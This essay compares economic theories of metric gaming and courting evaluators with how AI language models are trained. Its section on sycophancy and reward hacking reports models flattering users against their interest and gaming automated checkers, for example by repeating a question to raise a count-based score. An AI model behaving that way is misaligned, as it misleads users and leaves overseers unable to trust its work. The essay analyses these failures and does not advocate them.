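# Gaming Metrics and Courting Evaluators: Organizational Economics and AI Training Failures

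## Judging work by a metric or by a supervisor

Employers rarely see everything their workers do, so they base pay and promotion on a stand-in for the work, either a number, such as units sold, or a manager's opinion. A theory in organizational economics, which studies how firms arrange work and pay, is that workers learn to distort the number when their pay depends on it and to please the supervisor when it depends on a supervisor. Developers of AI language models face a similar choice. They train some behaviour by rewarding answers that people like and some by rewarding answers that a computer program marks as correct. Either way, they can end up with a model that scores well without doing what they wanted.

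*Biased Supervision* (Delfgaauw and Souverijn, 2014) gives the example of a salesman in one shop of an electronics chain who can put his effort into selling or into service. Service adds little to this month's sales, but it builds the shop's reputation, which benefits the chain over the years. Headquarters sees only the sales figures, and if it pays him on those, he will sell too hard and neglect service. Headquarters could instead tie his pay to the evaluation of the store manager, who usually sees what he does all day. But she is also active in the local community and cares a great deal about her shop's reputation for good service, so he will serve customers more, and sell less, than the chain would like. The example illustrates a mathematical model and is not a case study, but it shows that both ways of judging him distort his effort, and can do so in opposite directions.

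*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studied a large vendor of business software whose accelerating commissions could make a deal worth much more to the salesperson in one quarter than in another. Salespeople timed their deals to earn more commission, and agreed to markedly lower prices in the quarters when closing a deal paid them best. The mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8% of its revenue. Using a manager's rating instead of commissions would have removed the reason to time deals this way, but it would have given the staff a reason to spend time agreeing with the manager or making sure she noticed their successes. Economists use the term "influence activity" for effort spent changing a decision-maker's beliefs or goodwill for one's own benefit.

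*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) lays out the standard account of a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. The two sign a pay contract, the agent chooses an action that the principal cannot see, and the contract sets the agent's pay according to the result, which also depends on luck. A principal who could see the action would simply pay for the right one. But a principal who sees only the result cannot tell hard work from good luck, and so has to base pay on some indicator.

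An objective metric is an indicator that follows from a rule fixed in advance, such as units sold or tests passed. A subjective evaluation is a judgement that the contract leaves to a person's discretion and that no outsider can recompute. Gaming means raising one's measured or judged performance without serving the principal's goal in proportion. It need not be fraudulent or useless. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes division managers at the food company H.J. Heinz who earned a bonus only if earnings rose on the year before. They delivered steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying for services before receiving them. The customers got their goods and the company got its services, but the company lost a good deal of flexibility, which the bonus formula did not take into account.

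### Why firms use ratings that no court can enforce

A formal contract has to name terms that a third party can check afterwards. If a firm promises a salesman 5% of sales and then refuses to pay, he can take his invoices to court. But he has no similar evidence that he was cooperative and dependable, so if the firm promises a bonus for those qualities, it can deny that he showed them and keep the money.

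Baker and colleagues call a court-enforceable promise an explicit contract and the other kind an implicit one. The only thing behind an implicit contract is the firm's wish to keep its reputation, and that sets a limit on how much it can credibly promise. Let $b$ be the bonus, $V$ the profit the firm expects in each later period if workers go on trusting it, and $r$ its discount rate. Withholding the bonus saves $b$ today. It also costs the firm $V$ in every period to come, a stream worth $V/r$ today. So the firm keeps its word only if

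$$b \le \frac{V}{r}.$$

A firm can therefore promise large discretionary bonuses if it has a long and profitable future, but almost none if it expects to close next year.

This version assumes that a firm that breaks its word has no fallback. If it has one, the firm stands to lose only the profit it earns above what the fallback would bring. When a nearly perfect objective metric exists, the firm cannot sustain any subjective bonus, because it could cheat its workers, switch to paying on the metric, and lose very little. When the metric is less perfect, improving it can let the firm put more weight on the subjective bonus, because the relationship becomes more valuable and the firm has more to lose by cheating.

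Despite this weakness, firms use ratings mostly because a manager can see what the metric leaves out. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, is famous for paying by the piece, yet in a typical year half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on management's view of his cooperation, innovation and dependability. Gibbons reports that part of a currency trader's bonus at Citicorp depended on what the bank's salespeople thought of how he had handled their clients' orders, even though the bank could measure his results by valuing his positions at market prices every evening. *Objective versus Subjective Performance Indicators in Incentive Contracts* cites a 2003 study by Murphy and Oyer, which found that nearly two-thirds of the companies in its sample based bonuses partly on subjective assessments.

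A supervisor's rating can be as strong an incentive as a metric. Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, ran a randomized trial in 230 Pakistani schools that compared pay based on pupils' test scores, pay based on a manager's evaluation, and no incentive pay. Both incentive schemes raised test scores by similar amounts. But pupils did worse on other outcomes when their teachers' bonuses depended on test scores than when they depended on a manager's evaluation.

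### Two senses of "verifiable"

Economists and AI researchers use the word "verifiable" differently. In contract economics, a fact is verifiable if one party can prove it to a court. In AI training, an answer is verifiable if a program can check it. A court could check nearly anything a program can, but it can also decide questions that a program can't, such as whether a salesman lied to a customer, by hearing witnesses.

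Neither sense implies that the measure is good. A program can pass every test and still not work for the person who needs it. A number can also be verifiable even if the judgement behind it is not. In Delfgaauw and Souverijn's model, the store manager's report is verifiable because a court could confirm what she wrote, but the court could not confirm that the salesman deserved it. Similarly, when a developer asks one AI model to score another's answers, a program can record the score, but it is still the first model's opinion.

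Economists worry that a firm will withhold a promised bonus, but this problem has no obvious counterpart in AI training because the training software applies the reward automatically.

### How developers train a language model

The first stage of training a language model is pretraining. The developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjusts it to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its makers published the whole process. Its pretraining stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

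The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is poor at conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of prompting a large base model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model outputs George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based charities and some facts about the calendar of 2009, because text on the internet runs on like that. A model that has been through the later stages of training answers in two sentences and stops.

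Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first part of this work. The developer trains the model to predict good responses to example prompts, in the same way it learned to predict web text. The Olmo team used about 2.3 million examples for the smaller of its two reasoning models, and other AI models had written many of the responses.

After SFT comes preference-based training, which pushes the model toward answers that people, or models standing in for them, prefer. The classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces several answers to a prompt, and human raters say which they like better. From many such comparisons the developer trains a separate reward model, which gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

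$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}.$$

The developer then adjusts the language model $\pi$ to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved, and $\beta$ sets how heavily moving them is penalized. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what raters like and becomes unreliable on answers unlike those it was trained on.

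Two variations are common. Some developers replace the human raters with an AI judge. This is cheap to run at scale, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the judge may pass its own biases on to the model. Others use direct preference optimization (DPO), which drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

Verifiable-reward training (RLVR) keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces the learned reward model with a fixed, rule-based checker (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). In the formula above, $r(x,y)$ becomes 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. For mathematics, the Olmo team's checker compares the model's answer with a reference answer. For code, it runs the model's program against a set of test cases. For instructions such as a length limit, small functions check whether the response obeys every constraint.

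Reinforcement learning of either sort "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", as *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) report that a model trained with RLVR solved 96% of a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles at the first attempt, against 12% for the model it started from. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both models solved all of them, so training had mostly made a rare success common. Training can also make a rare trick common if the trick earns the reward.

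The two kinds of training are less distinct in practice than on paper, and the name of a training stage is a poor guide to who or what did the judging. About a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage were general chat, and an AI judge scored the answers to those. In the preference stage, the team built the DPO pairs for its reasoning models by taking the "better" answer from a large model and the "worse" one from a much smaller model, on the assumption that the large model had done better. Nobody judged the pairs, so there was no evaluator to please.

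Leading developers have moved further still from the textbook sequence. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 podcast, two of Olmo 3's developers say that reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning and that DPO has largely vanished from the leading recipes. Preferences are now usually one part of the reward in a larger reinforcement learning stage. Several laboratories also train separate specialist models, in mathematics or coding for instance, and then train a single model to imitate them all. *What Broke & Why* adds that work on reasoning and agents often skips preference tuning. Few commercial models are therefore trained by one method alone, so a fair comparison of methods has to look at single stages of training or at models that researchers build for the comparison.

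### Sycophancy and reward hacking

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) gives the example of a model acting as a financial adviser that recommends caution, then endorses the risky investment after the user pushes back. Some researchers define the term more narrowly so that they can measure it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as agreeing with a false view implied by the user's prompt, excluding mistakes the model would make anyway.

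Reward hacking, in the narrow sense, means earning reward by exploiting an automated checker without doing the intended task. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which some models scored by a count-based measure repeated the same question to raise the count.

Many researchers, including those behind *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, use "reward hacking" more broadly and count sycophancy as one form of it. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that every evaluator, whether a reward model or a set of unit tests, reduces what people want to a simple score, and that flattering a rater and tampering with a test both exploit what the score leaves out. This is a serious argument for treating the two as a single problem. However, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* reports that training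 methods that push a model's answers to agree with one another reliably reduced reward hacking and increased sycophancy. The flattering answers followed one rigid template of validation and praise, while the hacks varied widely between models. If the two behaviours were the same underneath, it would be strange for the same training to move them in opposite directions.

A risk of defining reward hacking narrowly, as the exploitation of automated checkers, is that it can then seem true by definition that training against checkers causes it. Avoiding this requires identifying each behaviour by what the model does, not by how its developers trained it. A model that learned only from human preferences might still write code that games its tests, and telling users what they want to hear might still occur in a model that learned only from checkers.

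Judging workers by a metric gives them a reason to distort the metric, while leaving the judgment to a supervisor gives them a reason to court the supervisor. It is an empirical question whether the same division predicts how AI training fails, with sycophancy coming from training on preferences and reward hacking from training against automated checkers.

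## How paying for a metric distorts effort

Steven Kerr's 1975 essay "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" collected examples of politicians, doctors, professors, orphanage directors and factory workers whose rewards led them away from what the people rewarding them wanted. Gibbons admits to "continuing embarrassment" that the classic economic model of incentives cannot represent the problem in Kerr's title. In that model the agent decides only how hard to work, and the result includes everything the principal cares about, so the agent can be lazy but cannot work hard at the wrong thing.

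Employees can raise the measure they are paid on at the expense of other things their employer values. Bartel (2017), in *Multitasking at work*, gives the examples of salespeople who offer discounts because their commission depends on sales rather than profit, and factory workers who skimp on quality because their employer pays them by the piece. To describe this behavior, a model needs at least two tasks and a measure that weights them differently than the principal would.

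### Tasks that compete for attention

Most later work starts from the model in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Their main example was the controversy at the time over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to sacrifice curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills tested in standardized exams. In the older theory, the only drawback of a bonus was that it made the teacher's pay uncertain, so the theory left out the opponents' concern.

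In the model, a teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which the test measures with some error, and higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. Effort on one makes further effort on the other more tiring. The model also assumes that she will do some of both without a bonus, since most people like their work up to a point. This assumption matters because if she did nothing without a bonus, the school would have no unmeasured teaching to lose.

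Let $m$ be the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and $u$ the value of a little more effort on higher-order thinking. Let $k$ be the amount of higher-order teaching that she gives up for each unit of effort she adds to basic skills. If she does not mind risk, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is

$$b = m - k\,u.$$

The best bonus equals the value of the extra drilling minus the value of the higher-order teaching it displaces. Suppose a unit of drilling is worth $m = 10$ and a unit of higher-order teaching is worth $u = 8$. If each unit of drilling displaces half a unit of higher-order teaching, the best bonus is 6. If it displaces a full unit, the best bonus is only 2. If higher-order teaching is worth 12 and drilling displaces it one for one, the formula gives −2, meaning that the school should pay the teacher less when scores go up. That would not work,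 because she could lower her pupils' scores without any effort. The school's best choice is then to offer no bonus, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

Noisy scores and risk aversion further reduce the best positive bonus. But the displacement term distinguishes this model from the older one, because it makes the right reward for one task depend on how well the employer can measure the others. An employer who wants more effort on a task can reward it or weaken the rewards for competing tasks, but only the second option is available if the employer can't measure the task.

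### When a flat wage is best

Contracts for remodelling a house rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be miserable for homeowners. Such a clause would be easy to write, and a court could enforce it. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that homeowners leave it out because they also want courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, which they cannot measure.

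Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor who is happy to work 40 hours a week without extra reward and does not mind how he divides them between careful work and speed. The job's value is the hours spent on careful work multiplied by the hours spent on speed. On a flat wage, he is willing to split his time as she asks, 20 hours each, and the job is worth 400. If she adds even a small bonus for speed, he does better by moving every hour to speed. He may well work longer weeks than before, but the job is worth nothing because none of his hours go to careful work.

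The best contract in this setting pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor does not mind risk. This result depends on the strong assumptions that the job is worthless without the unmeasured work and that the contractor can shift hours freely between tasks. If careless work finished on time still has some value, a large bonus for speed might be better than a fixed wage. And if the contractor can't shift hours so easily, a small bonus might move only a few of them.

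Commercial construction contracts often include bonuses or penalties for timing. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this to commercial building being more standardized, which lets the buyer specify and check quality, so the builder cannot save time by cutting corners. They also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design and each change would make the agreed completion date meaningless.

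They find a similar pattern in fast food. A franchisee of a chain such as McDonald's or Burger King keeps at least 90% of any extra sales after royalties, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit incentive pay. On their account, the franchisee already has a reason to protect the restaurant's long-term value because she owns it, and strong rewards for current sales keep her from being too cautious. The employed manager has no such stake, so strong rewards for sales would lead him to let the restaurant deteriorate. The comparison fits the model well, but people who buy a franchise may differ from people who take a salaried job in ways that also affect how a company should pay them.

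Besides adjusting the bonus, employers can change how they divide the work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, employers who can separate the tasks should give the easily measured ones to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. This doesn't help where speed and quality are two aspects of the same job. Employers can also forbid activities that compete with the work, such as personal phone calls or selling another firm's products. The model predicts more of these rules where performance is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that much of what people dislike about bureaucracy, including limits on influence activity, is a sensible response to that difficulty.

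### How much a distorted metric can deliver

George Baker (1992, 2002) developed a related model for calculating how much a given metric is worth. Gibbons sets out a simple version, and *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues, 2004) gives one that includes risk.

The agent chooses two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Leaving luck aside, the value he creates for the principal is

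$$f\cdot a = f_1a_1 + f_2a_2,$$

and his score on the metric is

$$g\cdot a = g_1a_1 + g_2a_2.$$

The numbers in $f$ measure how much each action is worth to the principal, and those in $g$ measure how much each action adds to the score. The agent's pay is a salary $s$ plus $b$ times the score. His effort costs him $\tfrac12(a_1^2+a_2^2)$, so each further unit of an action costs more than the last.

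A little more of action 1 earns him $b\,g_1$ and costs him $a_1$. He keeps going until the two are equal, and does the same with action 2, so

$$a = b\,g.$$

The agent's effort depends on what the metric counts and how much it pays. The values in $f$ don't affect what he does, because nobody pays him for them.

The principal wants the bonus that makes the total surplus, the value created minus the cost of effort, as large as possible. Pay itself cancels out, since it only moves money from one party to the other, and the salary can divide the surplus in whatever way makes the agent willing to take the job. Putting $a=b\,g$ into the surplus gives

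$$S(b) = b\,(f\cdot g) - \tfrac12 b^2|g|^2,$$

where $|g|^2=g_1^2+g_2^2$. This is largest at

$$b^* = \frac{f\cdot g}{|g|^2}, \qquad S^* = \frac{(f\cdot g)^2}{2|g|^2}.$$

If the principal could see the actions and pay for them directly, she would choose $a=f$ and the surplus would be $\tfrac12|f|^2$, which economists call the first best. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the possible surplus that the metric can deliver:

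$$\frac{S^*}{S_{\text{first best}}} = \frac{(f\cdot g)^2}{|f|^2|g|^2} = \cos^2\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $f$ and $g$, drawn as two arrows. Baker proposed the cosine of this angle as a measure of how well a metric fits the principal's aims, and Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that its square is the share of surplus the metric delivers. The metric delivers all of the surplus at 0 degrees, 75% at 30 degrees, 25% at 60 degrees, and none at 90 degrees, so the best bonus at 90 degrees is zero.

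The length of $g$ does not affect this share. If a firm switches from counting sales in dollars to counting them in cents, every score becomes a hundred times larger, the best bonus rate becomes a hundred times smaller, and the salesman behaves exactly as before.

Suppose a salesman can put effort into both selling and service, which are equally valuable to the firm, but the firm counts only sales. Then $f=(1,1)$ and $g=(1,0)$. The best bonus is 1, and he responds with one unit of selling and no service. The value is 1 and the effort costs 0.5, so the surplus is 0.5. With one unit of each, the value would be 2, the cost 1 and the surplus 1. A higher bonus would not get the firm any service. At a bonus of 2, he would sell twice as much, but the value and the cost of effort would both be 2, leaving no surplus.

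**A metric that counts something useless.** Now suppose that only selling is valuable, but the salesman can also raise this quarter's figure by persuading customers to place next quarter's orders early. Then $f=(1,0)$ and $g=(1,1)$, and the second action is pure gaming. If the firm sets the bonus at 1, he does one unit of each, which creates a value of 1 at a cost of 1, so the surplus is zero. The best bonus is 0.5. He then does half a unit of each, which creates a value of 0.5 at a cost of 0.25, so the surplus is 0.25, compared with a possible 0.5.

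Both metrics are 45 degrees off and deliver half of what is possible, but the losses have different causes. With the metric that leaves out service, salespeople do exactly the right amount of selling, and the whole loss is the missing service. With the metric that counts early orders, half of the loss is the effort spent moving orders around. The other half is lost selling, because the firm has cut the bonus to discourage gaming. Gaming can therefore cause large losses even where an observer sees little of it.

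At the best bonus both salesmen have a score of 1, so the firm cannot tell from the score alone which problem it has. The salesman who neglects service has created a value of 1, and the firm would find nothing wrong if it checked his score against what he sold. The salesman who moves orders has created only half as much value.

These calculations assume that the useless action takes as much effort as the useful one. If it takes a tenth as much, the agent does ten times as much of it at any given bonus. The best bonus falls from 0.5 to about 0.09, and the surplus from 0.25 to about 0.05. Paying people on a metric that is easy to game is hardly worthwhile, even if the metric also counts everything that matters.

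Baker's model and the contractor example lead to opposite conclusions about flat wages. In Baker's model a flat wage produces no effort, so some bonus is nearly always worth paying, even on a poor metric. Gibbons points out that the simple cost function used here rules out competition between tasks. The salesman therefore neglects service because nobody pays for it, not because the bonus draws him away from it. The contractor works without a bonus, and a bonus for speed draws him away from the care he was already taking. Before introducing a bonus, an employer has to know which of these her workers resemble, and she cannot learn that from the metric alone.

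### What makes a metric good

Gibbons credits Baker with showing that a metric can closely track the thing it stands for and still distort effort once someone's pay depends on it. A division's accounting earnings and the company's share price may rise and fall together because the same business cycle affects both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager whose bonus depends on them has a reason to ignore the long run.

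Noise is a separate problem. Let $\rho$ be the agent's dislike of risk and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the luck in his score. Budde shows that the share of surplus that survives is then

$$\cos^2\theta \times \frac{1}{1+\rho\sigma^2/|g|^2}.$$

If $\rho\sigma^2$ is 1 in the case of the neglected service, the second factor is a half and the firm gets a quarter of the possible surplus. Because the two factors multiply, a very precise metric can still be nearly useless if it rewards the wrong work. An employer may also face a trade-off between precision and distortion. Gibbs and colleagues observe that firms sometimes choose a narrower measure because luck affects it less, which worsens the distortion.

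Some jobs have metrics that are close to ideal. Gibbons cites Edward Lazear's study of a company that installs car windshields, where output rose after it replaced salaries with piece rates. Part of the increase came from harder work and part from attracting people who did well under piece rates. But few jobs are as narrow or as easy to monitor as fitting a windshield.

### Neglect, padding and falsification

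Economists use "gaming" for several kinds of behaviour. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) lists three: moving effort from valuable tasks to measured ones, exploiting classification rules to make performance look better, and timing decisions to catch a temporarily high reward. A slightly different division is more useful for deciding what to do about gaming.

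Neglect means doing too little of something valuable because the metric gives it too little weight or none. In Baker's notation, the action has a positive entry in $f$ and a small or zero entry in $g$. The worker need not do anything improper, and an audit will find nothing wrong because the reported number is accurate. The remedies are to measure the neglected task or to weaken the incentive on the measured ones.

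Padding means taking real actions that raise the number but do little or nothing for the principal, or even harm her. Such an action has a positive entry in $g$ and a zero or negative one in $f$. Gibbs and colleagues call this manipulation and treat it as a special case of distortion. They also describe a subtler form, in which the worker uses information he learns after the employer has set the terms of his pay. For example, a manager may discover in December that a shipment could just as well leave in January, and choose the date that suits his bonus. Baker's 1992 paper modelled this situation, in which the employer cannot know in advance how bad the distortion will be. Padding usually also includes exploiting classification rules and choosing when to act in order to increase reward.

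Falsification means breaking the rules for producing the number, so that the record no longer matches what the metric would have shown. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her classes the answers to questions on statewide tests to improve her own performance rating. A properly supervised retest would have shown that the scores were worthless. The model can treat cheating as one more useless action, but the agent's decision also depends on his chance of being caught and the consequences. Audits and punishment can therefore deter falsification without changing the bonus.

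Padding, like falsification, can be dishonest, and paying only for real sales doesn't stop salespeople from lying to get them. Gibbons recounts that Dun & Bradstreet, which sold credit reports, paid its salespeople commission only if a customer bought a larger subscription than the year before. Customers sued, alleging that salespeople had overstated their past usage to sell them more than they needed. If the allegations were true, this was fraud, but the larger subscriptions were real sales, so an audit would have found the sales figures accurate.

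### Where the model breaks down

Baker's model assumes that pay rises linearly with the score. Many bonus plans instead have a threshold, which encourages its own kind of gaming. Once a worker has passed the year's target, the bonus gives them no reason to keep working, while a worker just short of it has a strong reason to shift results from next year into this one. Gibbons distinguishes this from the gaming that the metric itself causes. The Heinz managers' bonus depended on beating last year's earnings, so some of their shifting of dates was a response to the threshold. A linear bonus would have weakened that motive but would still have rewarded earnings over whatever earnings leave out.

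The model also uses a single metric. With a second one, the firm in the first sales example could pay separately for service and get everything it wanted. In the other example, it could count early orders and subtract them. Gibbs and colleagues surveyed managers at car dealerships about the measures behind their bonuses and found that firms seem to combine measures in a similar way. The largest bonus tended to be based on the best available measure, and further bonuses seemed to encourage cooperation and discourage manipulation. Discretionary bonuses appeared to do the same, which fits Baker and colleagues' argument that subjective judgements can soften the distortions of an objective measure. The evidence on the measures' quality comes from the managers' own answers, so it reflects how they saw their incentives.

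Another assumption is that the metric stays fixed and that the agent knows exactly how it determines pay. Examiners have long withheld this kind of knowledge, because students who do not know which questions will come up have to study the whole syllabus. Jeremy Bentham recommended such uncertainty for civil service tests in 1830. Ederer and colleagues work out when it is a good idea. In their model, the worker has two tasks and knows which one he finds easier, but the employer does not, and she wants a balance of both. If she announces a linear pay scheme, at least one type of worker will drop a task altogether, and letting workers choose from a menu of such schemes does not solve the problem. She instead announces two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and says that a coin toss will decide between them after he has done the work. A worker who dislikes risk protects himself by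 doing some of both.

Secrecy also exposes the worker to more risk, which the employer has to pay him for. It is not worth the extra pay if the employer already knows which task he finds easier, if he doesn't much mind risk, or if she has little need for him to balance his effort. It works best when he only slightly prefers one task, or when he is very averse to risk and the measures are precise. The coin toss does not draw any more effort to a task that appears in neither formula.

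Doing one task may also make another easier. A teacher whose pupils read better may find it easier to teach them to think. Then $k$ in the formula for her bonus is negative, and there is a second reason to reward the measured skill. Budde works through a version of the second sales example in which each action makes the other easier. Because the action that looked like pure gaming now helps with selling, the firm would want a third of a unit of it even if it could dictate both actions. The same metric now delivers three quarters of the surplus, up from half. A metric's distortion therefore depends both on what it counts and on how doing one task affects the difficulty of the others.

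A worker who cares about the unmeasured task is less likely to neglect it. If the salesman in the first example enjoys giving good service enough to provide one unit of it without extra pay, a bonus of 1 on sales leads him to do exactly what the firm wants. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, argues that firms should hire managers whose preferences lean toward whatever is hard to measure, then offer them strong bonuses for the rest. This could explain why a company that professes environmental and social goals may tie little of its chief executive's pay to them, since it has hired someone who already cares about them. But how much a strong bonus can still distort effort depends on how easily tasks substitute for one another. If they are perfect substitutes, as they are for the contractor, even a worker who likes careful work will abandon it once he values the bonus for speed more than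 the pleasure of working carefully.

Klein (2012), in *A New Approach to Multitask Agency Problems*, describes a paper by Omar Al-Ubaydli, Steffen Andersen, Uri Gneezy and John List which argues that an employer who offers piece rates signals that she is good at monitoring in general. A worker who infers this may also take more care over quality, in case she is checking that too. The multitask model predicts the opposite. The effect depends on the worker not knowing how closely the employer is watching, so it seems more likely to hold for a new employee than for one who has had years to find out what she checks.

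## Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the record of gamed metrics

Two well-known warnings about metrics are about fifteen years older than Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Charles Goodhart, an economist then at the Bank of England, made his in 1975 about the money supply, and Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made his in 1976 about social statistics. The warnings differ on what goes wrong, though people often quote them as the same claim, and neither is quite what the multitask model predicts.

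### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern wrote

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Economists can measure the money supply in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had moved most steadily with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had picked. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central banking blog, Goodhart recalls telling a conference in Sydney that a pattern economists have found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on some limited observations but no theory.

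Economists later tied Goodhart's line to the Lucas critique, the argument that people change their behaviour when the government changes how it tries to control them. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the original regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions of the time. Goodhart adds that authorities like to show that they have met their targets, so they may overlook manipulation. The multitask model does not account for this, because its principal never benefits from fooling herself.

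Goodhart's law concerns how much a user can infer from a number, while the multitask model concerns how workers divide their effort among tasks. Either the inference or the division of effort can go wrong without the other. A salesman who neglects service, for example, still has an accurate sales figure. The model can also be used to calculate the best size for a bonus, which Goodhart's law does not address, so someone who knows only the law cannot tell whether to drop a target or attach less money to it.

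Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The first claim resembles Goodhart's law, but the second is a separate claim about damage to the work itself.

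One of Campbell's examples was the pressure on American police departments to solve a high proportion of recorded crimes, which corrupted both the crime statistics and the justice system. Some officers distorted the statistics by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case. The police also gained when a burglar confessed to old unsolved burglaries, so a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more of them, including some he had probably not committed.

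Campbell also noticed that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had almost none. He thought this trust was justified because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while very little had depended on census figures until recently. He admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal and wanted researchers to find out why a few indicators, such as the cost-of-living index, seemed fairly immune to gaming.

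The second part of Campbell's law is close to the worry behind Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model. Campbell considered school tests a good indicator of achievement under normal teaching, but a bad one once higher scores become the purpose of teaching. But Campbell's law applies even without a bonus, as long as somebody uses the number to make decisions. It also covers falsified records.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits her with popularising a reformulation by Keith Hoskin. Her sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's but makes a stronger claim, because she left out his "tend to".

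Taken literally, it is too strong. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat a score $M$ as the sum of the goal $G$ and a discrepancy $\xi$, and ask what happens to the goal among cases with extremely high scores. If $G$ and $\xi$ are unrelated, both follow a bell curve around zero, and $G$ varies more than $\xi$, then for a very high cut-off $m$

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M>m] \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)+\operatorname{Var}(\xi)}\, m.$$

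When the goal has a variance of 4 and the discrepancy a variance of 1, the goal averages about 80% of the cut-off, so selecting for higher scores keeps increasing the goal. Among those high scorers, however, the correlation between score and goal shrinks towards zero, so the score becomes useless for ranking them. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case. If huge discrepancies are much more common than a bell curve allows, the top scores can come almost entirely from the discrepancy, and in one of their examples the goal falls to its minimum. Their model only selects high scores, and nobody in it changes their behaviour to get one. It shows that a measure can stop being good in Strathern's sense while selecting for it still improves the goal.

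Goodhart and Campbell were writing about statistics, but their wording can also cover opinions recorded as numbers. For example, managers' ratings might predict future sales only until a firm starts basing promotions on them. Campbell came closest to describing the courting of evaluators when he discussed opinion surveys. He expected that if survey results determined which local services got money, political organisations would campaign for particular answers and residents would exaggerate their complaints. Such campaigning is an influence activity, since it aims to change what the evaluators report. But neither law distinguishes changing the work from changing the mind of the person who judges it, and neither applies when a manager promotes a favourite without recording a score.

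### Teachers who changed the answers

The geography teacher Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, who gave her classes the answers to a statewide test, was a single case from the news. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt estimated how common such cheating was in the Chicago public schools, where pupils took a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics every year. Using each pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000, they looked for two signs that a teacher or administrator had tampered with a class's results.

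The first was a large jump in scores that vanished the following year, since pupils cannot build on knowledge they never had. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's gain this year, $R_t$, and the same pupils' gain next year, $R_{t+1}$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

$$R_t^2 + (1-R_{t+1})^2.$$

A class in the middle of the ranking both years gets 0.5, while a class at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next gets about 1.7.

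The second sign of cheating was an odd pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry will change the same block of questions for many pupils, so Jacob and Levitt searched every class for the run of identical answers least likely to occur by chance. They also checked whether answers across the class were too similar, whether the similarity was concentrated on a few questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

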